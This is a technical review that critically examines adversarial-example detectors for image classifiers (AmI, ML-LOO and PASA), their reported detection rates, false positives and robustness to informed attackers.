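| Original network correct, image not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Original network correct, image flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Original network wrong, image flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Original network wrong, image not flagged | 3 | 0 |
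| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the original network had still recognised, or about 92%. With β at 60, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 such images. Ma and Ye classify these images as benign, but the attack had altered them without success, so AmI's false positive rate on unaltered faces might be lower than 92%. With β at 5, the second network also failed to identify the right person in any of the 1,320 images. It was probably so distorted that it misidentified almost everyone, in which case its answers would differ from the original's whether or not there had been an attack.

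The totals for the two runs also don't match. Changing β doesn't affect the original network, so the same images should fool it in both runs, but only 13 did in the β = 60 run, compared with 1,320 in the other. If both runs started from the same images, the 2,441 missing from the β = 60 column include 1,307 that fooled the original network, or 99% of the successful attacks. Ma and Ye don't explain the gap, and without those images the table can't show how well the default setting works.

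Their most direct response to Carlini is to claim that AmI reaches a 100% detection rate under his experimental conditions. Their evidence is three images that AmI missed with β at 60 but flagged with β at 5. This is not surprising, because AmI also flagged many correctly recognised images with β at 5.

Ma and Ye also report that AmI's results depend on the operating system and the deep learning framework. It detected none of four adversarial examples on Linux with Caffe, two of four on a Mac with PyTorch, and two of three on Windows with PyTorch. These samples are too small to establish a difference in detection rates. But the original network could label the same image differently under different software, and anyone who installs AmI would have to recheck its settings.

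### What each side measured

Ma and Ye argue that both sides used incomplete measures. They say the original evaluation overlooked false positives because it tested only adversarial examples. But Tao and colleagues did report false positive rates on two collections of ordinary photographs, so the criticism is unfair to them and applies better to Ma and Ye's own table of adjusted settings.

They object that Carlini evaluated AmI on images that both networks had misidentified in the same way, which AmI, by design, can't flag. They have a point, because the 0% shouldn't be taken as the share of all altered images that AmI would detect. But an attacker needs only one image that gets through. If such images can reliably be found, AmI offers little protection, however many others it would flag.

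Changing β to 5 doesn't remove this difficulty, because Ma and Ye chose the new setting after seeing the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that after any change to a defence, the next evaluation should assume an attacker who knows the new version, and it compares this final evaluation to measuring a model's accuracy on test data. By that analogy, adjusting β until AmI catches a fixed set of attacks is like adjusting a classifier until it gets a fixed set of examples right. The result is weak evidence that AmI will catch new attacks.

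Ma and Ye reran existing attacks that took no account of AmI or the new value of β, so they did not test AmI against an informed attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to such attacks a bare minimum that is necessary but not sufficient. Given Carlini's result, AmI doesn't meet even this minimum when β is 60. It may do so when β is 5, but only by flagging most of the faces that the original network had recognised correctly.

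Work on checking predictions against human-readable features continued after the dispute. *Interpretable adversarial example detection via high-level concept activation vector* (2025) applies a version of the idea to ImageNet, which has no fixed list of attributes like eyes and noses. It reports that small adversarial changes to an image produce large changes in tests of the concepts a model uses, and that a detector based on this has an average accuracy of over 95%. That is similar to AmI's original detection rate, but this detector, like AmI, needs to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works before anyone relies on it for security.

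## ML-LOO, a detector built on leave-one-out scores

AmI needs a list of facial features, so it can't protect a classifier of animals or handwritten digits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *ML-LOO* and proposed a detector that works with image classifiers in general. ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out) masks one part of an image at a time and records how much the network's output and some of its hidden neurons change. It flags the image if these changes vary too much from one part to another. In their preprint, Yang, Chen and colleagues criticised a rival detector as vulnerable to informed attackers but did not test ML-LOO against such attackers. They added this test in the version they presented at the AAAI conference (2020).

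### The spread of the scores

The idea for ML-LOO came from comparing maps of leave-one-out scores. Yang and colleagues computed the scores for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, before and after a Carlini–Wagner attack. The changes to the photographs were barely visible, but the maps looked clearly different. The scores were more spread out in the adversarial images, an effect that Yang and colleagues call feature disagreement.

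To measure the spread, they use the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores:

IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25)

Q(0.25) is the value that separates the lowest quarter of the scores from the rest, and Q(0.75) is the value that separates the highest quarter. Take two invented images with eight pixels each:

| Image | Leave-one-out scores | Q(0.25) | Q(0.75) | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
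| Normal | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | −0.20, −0.12, −0.05, 0.01, 0.06, 0.10, 0.18, 0.30 | −0.085 | 0.14 | 0.225 |

Each quartile is the midpoint between two neighbouring scores. No single pixel matters much in the normal image, while some pixels in the adversarial image support the predicted label and others count against it, and the interquartile range is about eleven times as large. The simplest version of the detector flags any image whose interquartile range exceeds a threshold.

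Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation. All three measures worked well, and the interquartile range had the highest AUC against each of the three attacks in the preprint's comparison. The interquartile range also ignores extreme values, which keeps a few odd pixels from causing a false alarm. If the largest score in the second image rose from 0.30 to 0.90, the standard deviation would more than double, from 0.15 to 0.32, but the interquartile range would stay at 0.225. For the same reason, the detector could miss a small sticker, because a handful of very high scores in one corner barely moves the quartiles unless the sticker also changes scores elsewhere. Yang and colleagues did not test backdoor triggers.

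The method can also use other attribution scores. In the preprint, the interquartile range of integrated gradients separated normal from adversarial images fairly well, though less well than leave-one-out scores did.

### Why confident attacks escape

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region, near the boundary where the network switches from one label to another. The arithmetic of probabilities suggests why scores would spread out there. In a classifier with two classes, the probability p of the predicted class depends on its lead z over the other class:

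p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If masking a pixel lowers the lead by a small amount δ, the probability p falls by about p(1 − p)δ. When δ is 0.1, the pixel's score is about 0.025 in an image classified with probability 0.55 and about 0.0001 in one classified with probability 0.999. The first score is roughly 250 times as large, even though masking the pixel lowers the lead equally in both images.

The spread of the output scores therefore partly measures how unsure the network is. Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary with widely spread scores. But the Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong label must lead the right one. With a large lead, the wrong label's probability is close to 1 and all the scores shrink towards zero, as they do for a normal image that the network classifies confidently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge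 that the interquartile range of the output scores fails to detect such images.

The detector could also raise false alarms on unaltered images, since a blurry photograph that might show either a cat or a dog can lie near the boundary. Yang and colleagues made their adversarial examples from images that the network had classified correctly, and used those same originals as the normal images. This excluded misclassified images, which are probably the ones with the least certain predictions and the ones the detector is most likely to flag.

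### Adding the hidden layers

ML-LOO checks inside the network for evidence that is missing from the output. An adversarial image is almost identical to the original, yet the network confidently assigns it to a different class. Its internal representation must therefore diverge from the original's somewhere along the layers. Yang and colleagues expected neurons in the middle layers to show uncertainty even when the output does not.

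For each chosen neuron n with value fₙ, they compute a leave-one-out score for every input feature i:

φₙ,ᵢ = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x with feature i masked)

They then take the interquartile range of each neuron's scores. One neuron's values may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, so the ranges can't simply be averaged. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, learns a weight wₙ for each neuron and a constant b from examples of normal and adversarial images:

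P(adversarial) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + Σ wₙ IQRₙ)))

For example, suppose the output has a weight of 4, one hidden neuron has a weight of 6, and b is −3. A normal image and a confident adversarial image both have an output range of 0.001, but the hidden neuron's range is 0.30 for the normal image and 0.75 for the adversarial one. The formula gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.82, almost entirely because of the hidden neuron.

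The drawback of the extra layers is that the builder has to supply adversarial examples for training. This makes ML-LOO a supervised detector, unlike the single-layer version.

### The cost of masking every pixel

Using the hidden neurons requires no extra runs of the network, or forward passes, because each run already computes their values. The number of runs is one more than the number of input features. Yang and colleagues count each colour value as a feature, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 features and takes 3,073 runs to score. A black-and-white digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 785, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, would take 150,529.

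The forward passes can run in parallel, but screening every input would still take thousands of times the computation of classification alone. *Segmentation Fault* (2021), which proposes a defence that needs less computation, makes the same criticism. It counts one pass per pixel, which would mean 1,024 masked versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

Yang and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest scoring a random sample of pixels. This seems promising, because a few hundred scores should give a reasonable estimate of the quartiles. Scoring 300 features of a CIFAR-10 image would take about a tenth of the passes. Yang and colleagues did not report how much accuracy the detector would lose.

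### Results on known attacks

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and two common image classifier designs, a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, for each CIFAR dataset.

Yang and colleagues ran six attacks. FGSM and PGD (another name for the basic iterative method in the AmI tests) limit how much any one pixel value can change. Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack are designed to keep the total change small, and JSMA is designed to change few pixels. The Boundary Attack is black-box and needs only the network's predicted labels. For each attack, they trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals, and tested it on another 1,000 of each.

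"ML-LOO: Detecting Adversarial Examples with Feature Attribution" compares ML-LOO with three earlier detectors that examine hidden layers. KD+BU combines an estimate of how common an input's hidden values are with a measure of the network's uncertainty. LID measures how an input's hidden values are arranged relative to those of its neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the hidden values of each class and measures how far an input lies from it.

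Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995, almost the same as LID's 0.990. ML-LOO's advantage is only clear at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, it detected 86% of the adversarial images, compared with 57% for Mahalanobis, 55% for LID and 1% for KD+BU. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, about 8% of the inputs ML-LOO flagged at this setting would be adversarial. On MNIST, ML-LOO detected at least 98% of the images from every attack at the same false positive rate.

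Yang and colleagues also say that ML-LOO detects over 95% of adversarial examples from most attacks at a 10% false positive rate. Their results support this, but that false positive rate would be as hard to accept for ML-LOO as it was for AmI.

The results for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet are less favourable. The percentages in the table are detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Mahalanobis AUC | ML-LOO AUC | Mahalanobis detection rate | ML-LOO detection rate |
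|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.966 | 0.977 | 48% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 0.977 | 0.976 | 51% | 24% |
| Boundary | 0.981 | 0.980 | 62% | 31% |
| JSMA | 0.947 | 0.964 | 41% | 12% |
| PGD | 0.768 | 0.997 | 3% | 99% |
| FGSM | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0% | 99% |

Mahalanobis detects more images from four of the six attacks, although ML-LOO has a higher AUC on two of those four and nearly the same AUC on the other two. For JSMA, ML-LOO has the higher AUC but detects fewer than a third as many images as Mahalanobis. Yang and colleagues say ML-LOO is superior for all the attacks that limit the size of the change, which is hard to reconcile with its detection rates for Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and Boundary on this network.

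With 1,000 normal test images, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so a different sample could noticeably change these detection rates. Still, ML-LOO trails by 15 to 31 percentage points on four attacks. Yang and colleagues could have made the results easier to judge by repeating the test with several samples.

The figures for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet look like a mistake. For all four detectors and all four measures, the numbers for Carlini–Wagner are identical to those for JSMA, the numbers for PGD to those for DeepFool, and the numbers for FGSM to those for Boundary. Different attacks are very unlikely to produce such a match. The Carlini–Wagner, PGD and FGSM columns are probably the wrong ones, because the repeated numbers resemble the CIFAR-100 ResNet results for JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary more closely than those for PGD and FGSM. For example,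 KD+BU has an AUC of 0.549 against both PGD and DeepFool on the DenseNet, while on the ResNet it has 0.855 against PGD and 0.610 against DeepFool. Until someone reruns the experiment, those three DenseNet columns are best ignored.

### Attacks with mixed confidence

Two earlier papers, one of them *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had found that LID performs badly when attackers vary the confidence of their adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, using Carlini–Wagner images generated with randomly chosen confidence settings. The network was about as confident in them as in normal images, so its confidence no longer helped to tell the two apart. They did the same with PGD by varying how much each pixel could change.

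They trained the detectors on the mixed images and tested them on mixed, low-confidence and high-confidence attacks. ML-LOO's results on the CIFAR-10 ResNet were:

| Attack in the test | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 34% |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed | 0.840 | 25% | 59% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% | 97% |
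| PGD, low confidence | 0.767 | 9% | 33% |
| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 60% | 84% |
| PGD, high confidence | 0.996 | 89% | 99% |

On the mixed Carlini–Wagner images, ML-LOO's AUC falls from 0.995 to 0.840, and its detection rate at 1% false positives falls from 86% to 25%. Much of its original success therefore probably came from the network's unusually low confidence in the adversarial images. Yang and colleagues don't compare ML-LOO with a detector that only checks the predicted probability, a comparison that would have shown how much the attribution scores add. But ML-LOO did much better on the mixed images than the other three detectors, whose AUCs were between 0.62 and 0.65, so its scores seem to carry some information beyond confidence.

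ML-LOO is best at detecting the high-confidence images, which defeat the single-layer version. This supports the decision to include hidden layers, but the size of the changes to the images may also help explain the result. For PGD, Yang and colleagues allowed each pixel value in the high-confidence images to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.005 in the low-confidence ones. A change six times as large probably leaves more traces in the hidden layers.

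The poor result for low confidence is more worrying. The main test, where ML-LOO's AUC was 0.995, also seems to have used low-confidence images, because KD+BU has the same figures in both tests. If so, changing only the training examples lowered ML-LOO's AUC on the same kind of attack from 0.995 to 0.711. Training the detector on images of mixed confidence, in case attackers vary the confidence of theirs, may therefore remove most of its ability to catch the simplest version of the attack. Combining two detectors, each trained on a different range of confidence, might help, but their false alarms would add up.

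### Attacks missing from the training data

In practice, nobody can train a detector on every attack it will need to detect. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on images produced by the Carlini–Wagner attack and tested it on the five other attacks, again with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The percentages are detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack in the test | AUC when trained on the same attack | AUC when trained on Carlini–Wagner | Detection rate when trained on the same attack | Detection rate when trained on Carlini–Wagner |
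|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.997 | 0.994 | 92% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 0.992 | 89% | 72% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.984 | 46% | 45% |
| PGD | 0.953 | 0.879 | 60% | 21% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.796 | 82% | 4% |

The PGD row compares results on mixed-confidence images. Yang and colleagues probably used these images in the transfer test, because KD+BU's PGD figures in that test exactly match its figures for the mixed images. Comparing the transfer result with ML-LOO's AUC of 0.999 for PGD in the main test would exaggerate the effect of changing the training attack.

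The detector transfers well to Boundary, DeepFool and JSMA but badly to FGSM, the simplest of the six attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 4% of FGSM images, fewer than LID and Mahalanobis do. Yang and colleagues' claim that ML-LOO has a significantly higher detection rate when false positives are rare holds for DeepFool and Boundary but not for FGSM. On JSMA, ML-LOO leads LID and Mahalanobis by only one or two points.

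They suggest that attacks may share features. One such feature could be closeness to the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, DeepFool and the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack all look for the smallest change that alters the label, so their images should end up near the boundary. FGSM instead takes one step of a fixed size, which can carry an image well past it. If this explanation is right, ML-LOO has learned to recognise images that only just have the wrong label, and a builder should also train the detector on attacks that make larger changes.

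### The informed attacker

The tests so far assume an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. For the AAAI version, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of both. Their attack looked for images that would change the label while keeping the spread of the attribution scores below the detector's threshold, which they set at a false positive rate of 5%. They tried it on three versions of the detector for the CIFAR-10 ResNet:

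| Detector | Images that changed the label | Images that passed the detector | Images that did both | Average size of the successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | n/a | 100% | 0.31 |
| Single-layer, standard deviation | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| Multi-layer, standard deviation | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| Multi-layer, interquartile range | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The single-layer version offers almost no protection. The attacker fools both the network and the detector on 93% of images, with changes only about 40% larger than before. The multi-layer versions do better. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the attack failed on 64% of images when the detector used the interquartile range.

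This figure combines two kinds of failure. Out of every 100 images, the attack failed to change the label of 42. The other 58 fooled the network, and the detector caught 22 of them, or about 38%. At the same false positive rate, it caught 98% against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The version with the standard deviation caught none of the images that fooled the network, so its whole benefit came from making the label harder to change.

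That benefit is real, because an attacker who has to satisfy two conditions has less freedom. But there is reason to think a better attack would succeed more often. The interquartile range is not differentiable, so an attacker can't compute its gradient in the usual way. Yang and colleagues' attacker reduced the standard deviation instead and assumed a fixed ratio between the two, which holds roughly when scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, the attacker is optimizing for the wrong value. The detector caught 22% of the images in this attack but none when the attacker could target the detector's own statistic, which suggests that this happened. The 36% is therefore better read as the success rate of this attack than as an upper limit.

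Scoring every pixel at each step of the attack also takes a lot of computation. When this was impractical, the attacker estimated the spread from a sample of pixels, which may have made the search less accurate. An attacker with more computing power could sample more pixels.

Yang and colleagues point out that successful changes had to be more than three times as large as before, but the changes are still small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of size 1.07 would alter each value by about 5 brightness levels out of 255. The high-confidence PGD attack allowed nearly 8 levels per value. A person glancing at the image probably would not notice the change, so the increase matters less in practice than it seems.

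In the AAAI paper, Yang and colleagues describe ML-LOO's performance against informed attackers as competitive. They cite earlier work in which LID and KD+BU failed such tests, but they did not run their own informed attack against those detectors or Mahalanobis, so the comparison rests on different attacks by different people. They also expect ML-LOO to do better with networks that have had adversarial training, though they didn't test this. Such networks should be harder to fool, but the preprint and the AAAI paper both cite evidence that the networks' attributions change less under small alterations to the input, which could weaken the signal ML-LOO relies on.

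### Later tests

*Segmentation Fault* reports a partial check by another group, which tested three new implementations of ML-LOO on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Their network classified 95.31% of a batch of 128 normal images correctly, and an attack could reduce its accuracy to around 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Adversarial images again had a larger interquartile range on average, which supports the original observation. But the ranges for normal and adversarial images could still overlap a good deal, so the difference in averages is only weak evidence of the detection rate at 1% false positives.

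More urgently, ML-LOO needs an independent test against an attacker who knows how it works. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, brought several published detectors close to chance with a single general-purpose attack, but they did not test ML-LOO. Their attack makes the hidden values of adversarial images resemble those of normal ones. ML-LOO might hold up better than those detectors because it measures how hidden values respond to masking, and two images with similar hidden values could still respond differently. However, its 36% failure rate against a weaker, improvised attack is not encouraging.

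## PASA, which tests how attributions respond to noise

ML-LOO scores only the original image. PASA, a later detector, also scores a noisy copy and flags the original if the two sets of results differ by an unusual amount. Attribution scores can change a lot even when the image barely changes, and PASA makes use of this apparent defect.

### Fragile attribution maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured this effect on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They raised or lowered every pixel value at random by 8 brightness levels, which is hard for a person to notice, and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. For each of the three attribution methods they tested (gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT), on average fewer than 30% of those pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

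Changes designed to move the scores had a much larger effect. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, one such change moved the highest scores from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the label. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Random changes mostly preserved the maps' overall shape, so they would matter more to a detector that compares scores pixel by pixel than to a person looking at the map.

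Fragile scores are a problem for detectors because ordinary camera noise could change a normal image's scores enough to cause a false alarm, and an attacker might be able to make a tampered image's scores look normal. The altered photographs in this experiment kept their correct labels, though. An attacker has a harder task, because the image must get a wrong label and normal-looking scores at the same time.

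Ghorbani and colleagues don't blame the attribution methods. A gradient describes how the network responds near one particular image. If the network responds differently near an almost identical image, the gradient ought to differ too. On this view, a steadier network should produce steadier maps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure steadiness by the largest change in the attribution map Φ that any small change to the input can cause:

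SENS(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

They report that adversarial training lowers this number for gradient maps, which supports the view that the network is responsible. But averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, which leaves the network unchanged, also reduced the sensitivity on MNIST, from 0.86 to 0.23. The attribution method therefore seems partly responsible too, although a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 showed no improvement, with a sensitivity of 1.15 both times.

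Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved a closer link for single-layer networks, where ordinary training with a penalty for unstable integrated-gradients scores is equivalent to adversarial training. Their experiments on deeper networks show that adversarial training concentrates the scores on fewer pixels, but do not show that it makes them more stable.

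### Counting how often the label holds

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, also test a prediction by altering the input, but they use the attribution scores to decide what to alter. Their method computes a score Aⱼ for each feature xⱼ and makes many copies of the input in which some features have their reference values. It chooses the features to replace at random, with probability

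Pⱼ = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|

When the reference value is zero, Aⱼ/xⱼ approximates how strongly the output responds to feature j, so the copies mostly lose features that the prediction depends on. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label, so it is 0.75 if 150 of 200 copies keep it. The method needs no training data, so someone who has only the trained model can use it.

For example, Jha and colleagues masked the top 4% of the attributions for a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and the network still recognised the boat. When they added a patch that made the network classify the image as a banana, masking the highest-scoring features often restored the label "yawl". This test should work well for small patches, which ML-LOO's interquartile range could miss.

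But the published formula can't be the whole procedure. Its probabilities add up to 1, so a copy would lose only about one feature on average. That is too few to change most labels, so the experiments presumably removed more features.

The clearest results are for unfamiliar inputs. Jha and colleagues gave a digit classifier images of clothing and letters, which it could not label correctly. A detector that flagged every input with a confidence of 0.85 or less would catch 81% of the clothing images and 74% of the letters, but also flag 30% of the ordinary digits. Confidence was also low on most adversarial examples from several attacks, including FGSM, PGD and visible patches, but the paper reports these results only as curves. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the attributions. They argue that fooling both the network and the confidence measure is harder than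 fooling the network alone, but did not test this.

### How PASA works

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, replaced this count of labels with two finer measurements. The name stands for prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis. PASA processes an image x in four steps:

1. It makes a copy x′ by adding Gaussian noise, which consists of random amounts drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of the noise is the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values, multiplied by a setting called the spread.
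2. It runs both images through the network and compares their logits Z, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities.
3. It computes an integrated-gradients map for each image, using the same reference input u, and compares the maps.
4. It checks both differences against thresholds learned from normal images.

The two differences are

δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁

δ₂ = ‖IG(x′, u) − IG(x, u)‖₁

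where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. In an invented example with three classes and four pixels, they come out as follows:

| | Original image | Noisy copy | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 3.2, 1.5, 0.9 | δ₁ = 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0, 1.4, −0.4, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.6, 0.2, −0.1 | δ₂ = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.1 = 2.4 |

Whether these values are suspicious depends on the dataset. If normal images rarely exceed 3 for δ₁ and 4 for δ₂, this image passes, but if they rarely fall below 2.5 and 3.5, PASA should flag it for reacting too little to noise.

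To set the thresholds, Bhusal and colleagues measured 5,000 normal training images and chose values that would flag 1%, 5% or 10% of a separate set of normal images. They describe the final rule inconsistently, writing in one place that PASA rejects an image if either measure fails its test, and in another that it accepts an image if either measure passes. If each test flags 5% of normal images and the two are independent, the first rule flags 9.75% of normal images and the second flags 0.25%.

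### Which images react more to noise

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial images are generally more sensitive to noise than normal ones on MNIST, but less sensitive on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They suggest that normal digits occupy a small, well-learned region of the space of possible images, where a little noise makes no difference, while noise easily pushes adversarial digits out of that region. Photographs are more varied, and many normal ones lie close to a boundary between classes, so noise changes the network's output substantially. Adversarial photographs lie far from the training data and from the boundary, where noise changes the output less.

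Their evidence for this is a two-dimensional projection of the networks' internal features, in which adversarial digits overlap with normal ones, while adversarial CIFAR-10 images are mostly separate from normal images. This fits the explanation, but the difference could also come from the amount of noise added to each dataset. The noise spread was 0.005 for MNIST, 0.15 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.35 for ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 images got 30 times as much noise as digits, relative to their range of pixel values.

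The direction also seems to depend on the attack. Bhusal and colleagues tested each measure on its own and reported these AUCs, where 8/255 means that a pixel value could change by at most 8 levels out of 255:

| Network and attack | Logit change alone | Attribution change alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM at 8/255 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
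| CIFAR-10 ResNet, FGSM at 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, PGD at 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet ResNet, FGSM at 32/255 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet ResNet, PGD at 32/255 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

If the detector tests for one direction of change on each dataset, an AUC far below 0.5 means that the attack moves the measure the other way. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, reversing the test would let the logit change separate PGD images from normal ones fairly well, but it would then fail on FGSM. Using both measures often compensates for this. Bhusal and colleagues don't explain how they combined the measures into the single score that an AUC requires, so it is hard to tell why the combination works so well in the last row.

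The same results undermine part of the theory behind PASA. Bhusal and colleagues use a formula from Chalasani and colleagues for one-layer networks to argue that the change in the attribution map is roughly proportional to the change in the output. If this held in deep networks, the second measure would add little to the first. But for PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, one measure has an AUC of 0.13 and the other has an AUC of 0.88.

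Someone using PASA on a new dataset can therefore learn from normal images how large the two changes usually are, but not whether an attack will make them larger or smaller. The detector can flag unusual values in both directions, but if it may flag only 5% of normal images, it must set its limits at the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5%, and will miss some attacks that a one-sided test would catch. Testing known attacks can show the direction instead, but the detector may then fail on new ones, as supervised detectors can.

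Bhusal and colleagues used known attacks to choose PASA's most important setting, the spread of the noise. They tried several spreads for each dataset and kept the one that detected adversarial images best. They still call PASA unsupervised and attack-agnostic because it learns its thresholds from normal images alone. Tuning the noise this way also gives PASA an advantage in the comparisons, because some of the rival detectors used settings from their original papers.

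### Results on known attacks

For each attack, Bhusal and colleagues used 1,000 normal images that the network had classified correctly and 1,000 adversarial ones, and repeated the test ten times with new samples. In their experiments, PGD differs from the basic iterative method (BIM) in that it starts from a random point and takes 40 steps instead of 10. Auto-PGD is a version that adjusts its own step size. The table gives PASA's AUC at the smallest and largest changes they tested, with averages over all 14 combinations of attack and size:

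| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 VGG | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-100 ResNet | ImageNet MobileNet | ImageNet ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| FGSM, 64/255 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| PGD, 64/255 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BIM, 8/255 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
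| BIM, 64/255 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| PASA, average | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Best rival, average | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

PASA generally does better when the attack makes larger changes. This raises its averages but doesn't make it much more useful, because a change of 64 levels is a quarter of the brightness range and a person could often see it. At 8 levels, the results are uneven. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, PASA detected 99% of PGD images on the ImageNet ResNet but only 13% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, despite a fairly good AUC of 0.83 on the latter. A low AUC can also be misleading. For BIM on MobileNet, the AUC was 0.51, close to chance, but PASA detected 27% of the images at the same setting.

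Bhusal and colleagues attribute the weak MNIST results for BIM and Carlini–Wagner to the low resolution of the digits, which gives integrated gradients less information to use. But PASA detects FGSM and PGD almost perfectly on the same digits, so resolution can't be the whole explanation. Bhusal and colleagues also report a poor result for a version of PGD that limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA's AUC against this attack was 0.59, slightly better than that of the detectors it was compared with.

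Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on a network that classifies internet traffic as normal or malicious. Its AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for five attacks. The attacks altered the numerical features that describe the traffic, and the researchers caution that real traffic might not be able to produce the altered features.

### The comparison with other detectors

The paper's main claim is that PASA beats other unsupervised detectors by an average of 14% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet. These are differences in AUC, so 14% means 0.14. The other detectors were feature squeezing, an integrated-gradients detector, a noise-based detector called TWS, and MagNet, which measures how accurately a network trained on normal images can reconstruct the input.

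The CIFAR-10 figure applies only to the ResNet, where PASA averaged 0.93 and MagNet 0.79. On the VGG network, PASA led by 0.01. Averaging over both networks, as the ImageNet figure appears to do, would give a lead of about 0.075. Even the small lead on VGG is uncertain, because the full detector did worse on that network in the separate test of PASA's components. For PGD at 16/255, its AUC was 0.61 in that test instead of 0.82. With the figures from that test, PASA's average on VGG would be about 0.73, below MagNet's.

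PASA's lead on ImageNet is large mainly because the other four methods scored so poorly. They all averaged below 0.5 on both networks, which is worse than random guessing, while PASA scored 0.33 above random guessing. MagNet may have been at a particular disadvantage because Bhusal and colleagues reused a design meant for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

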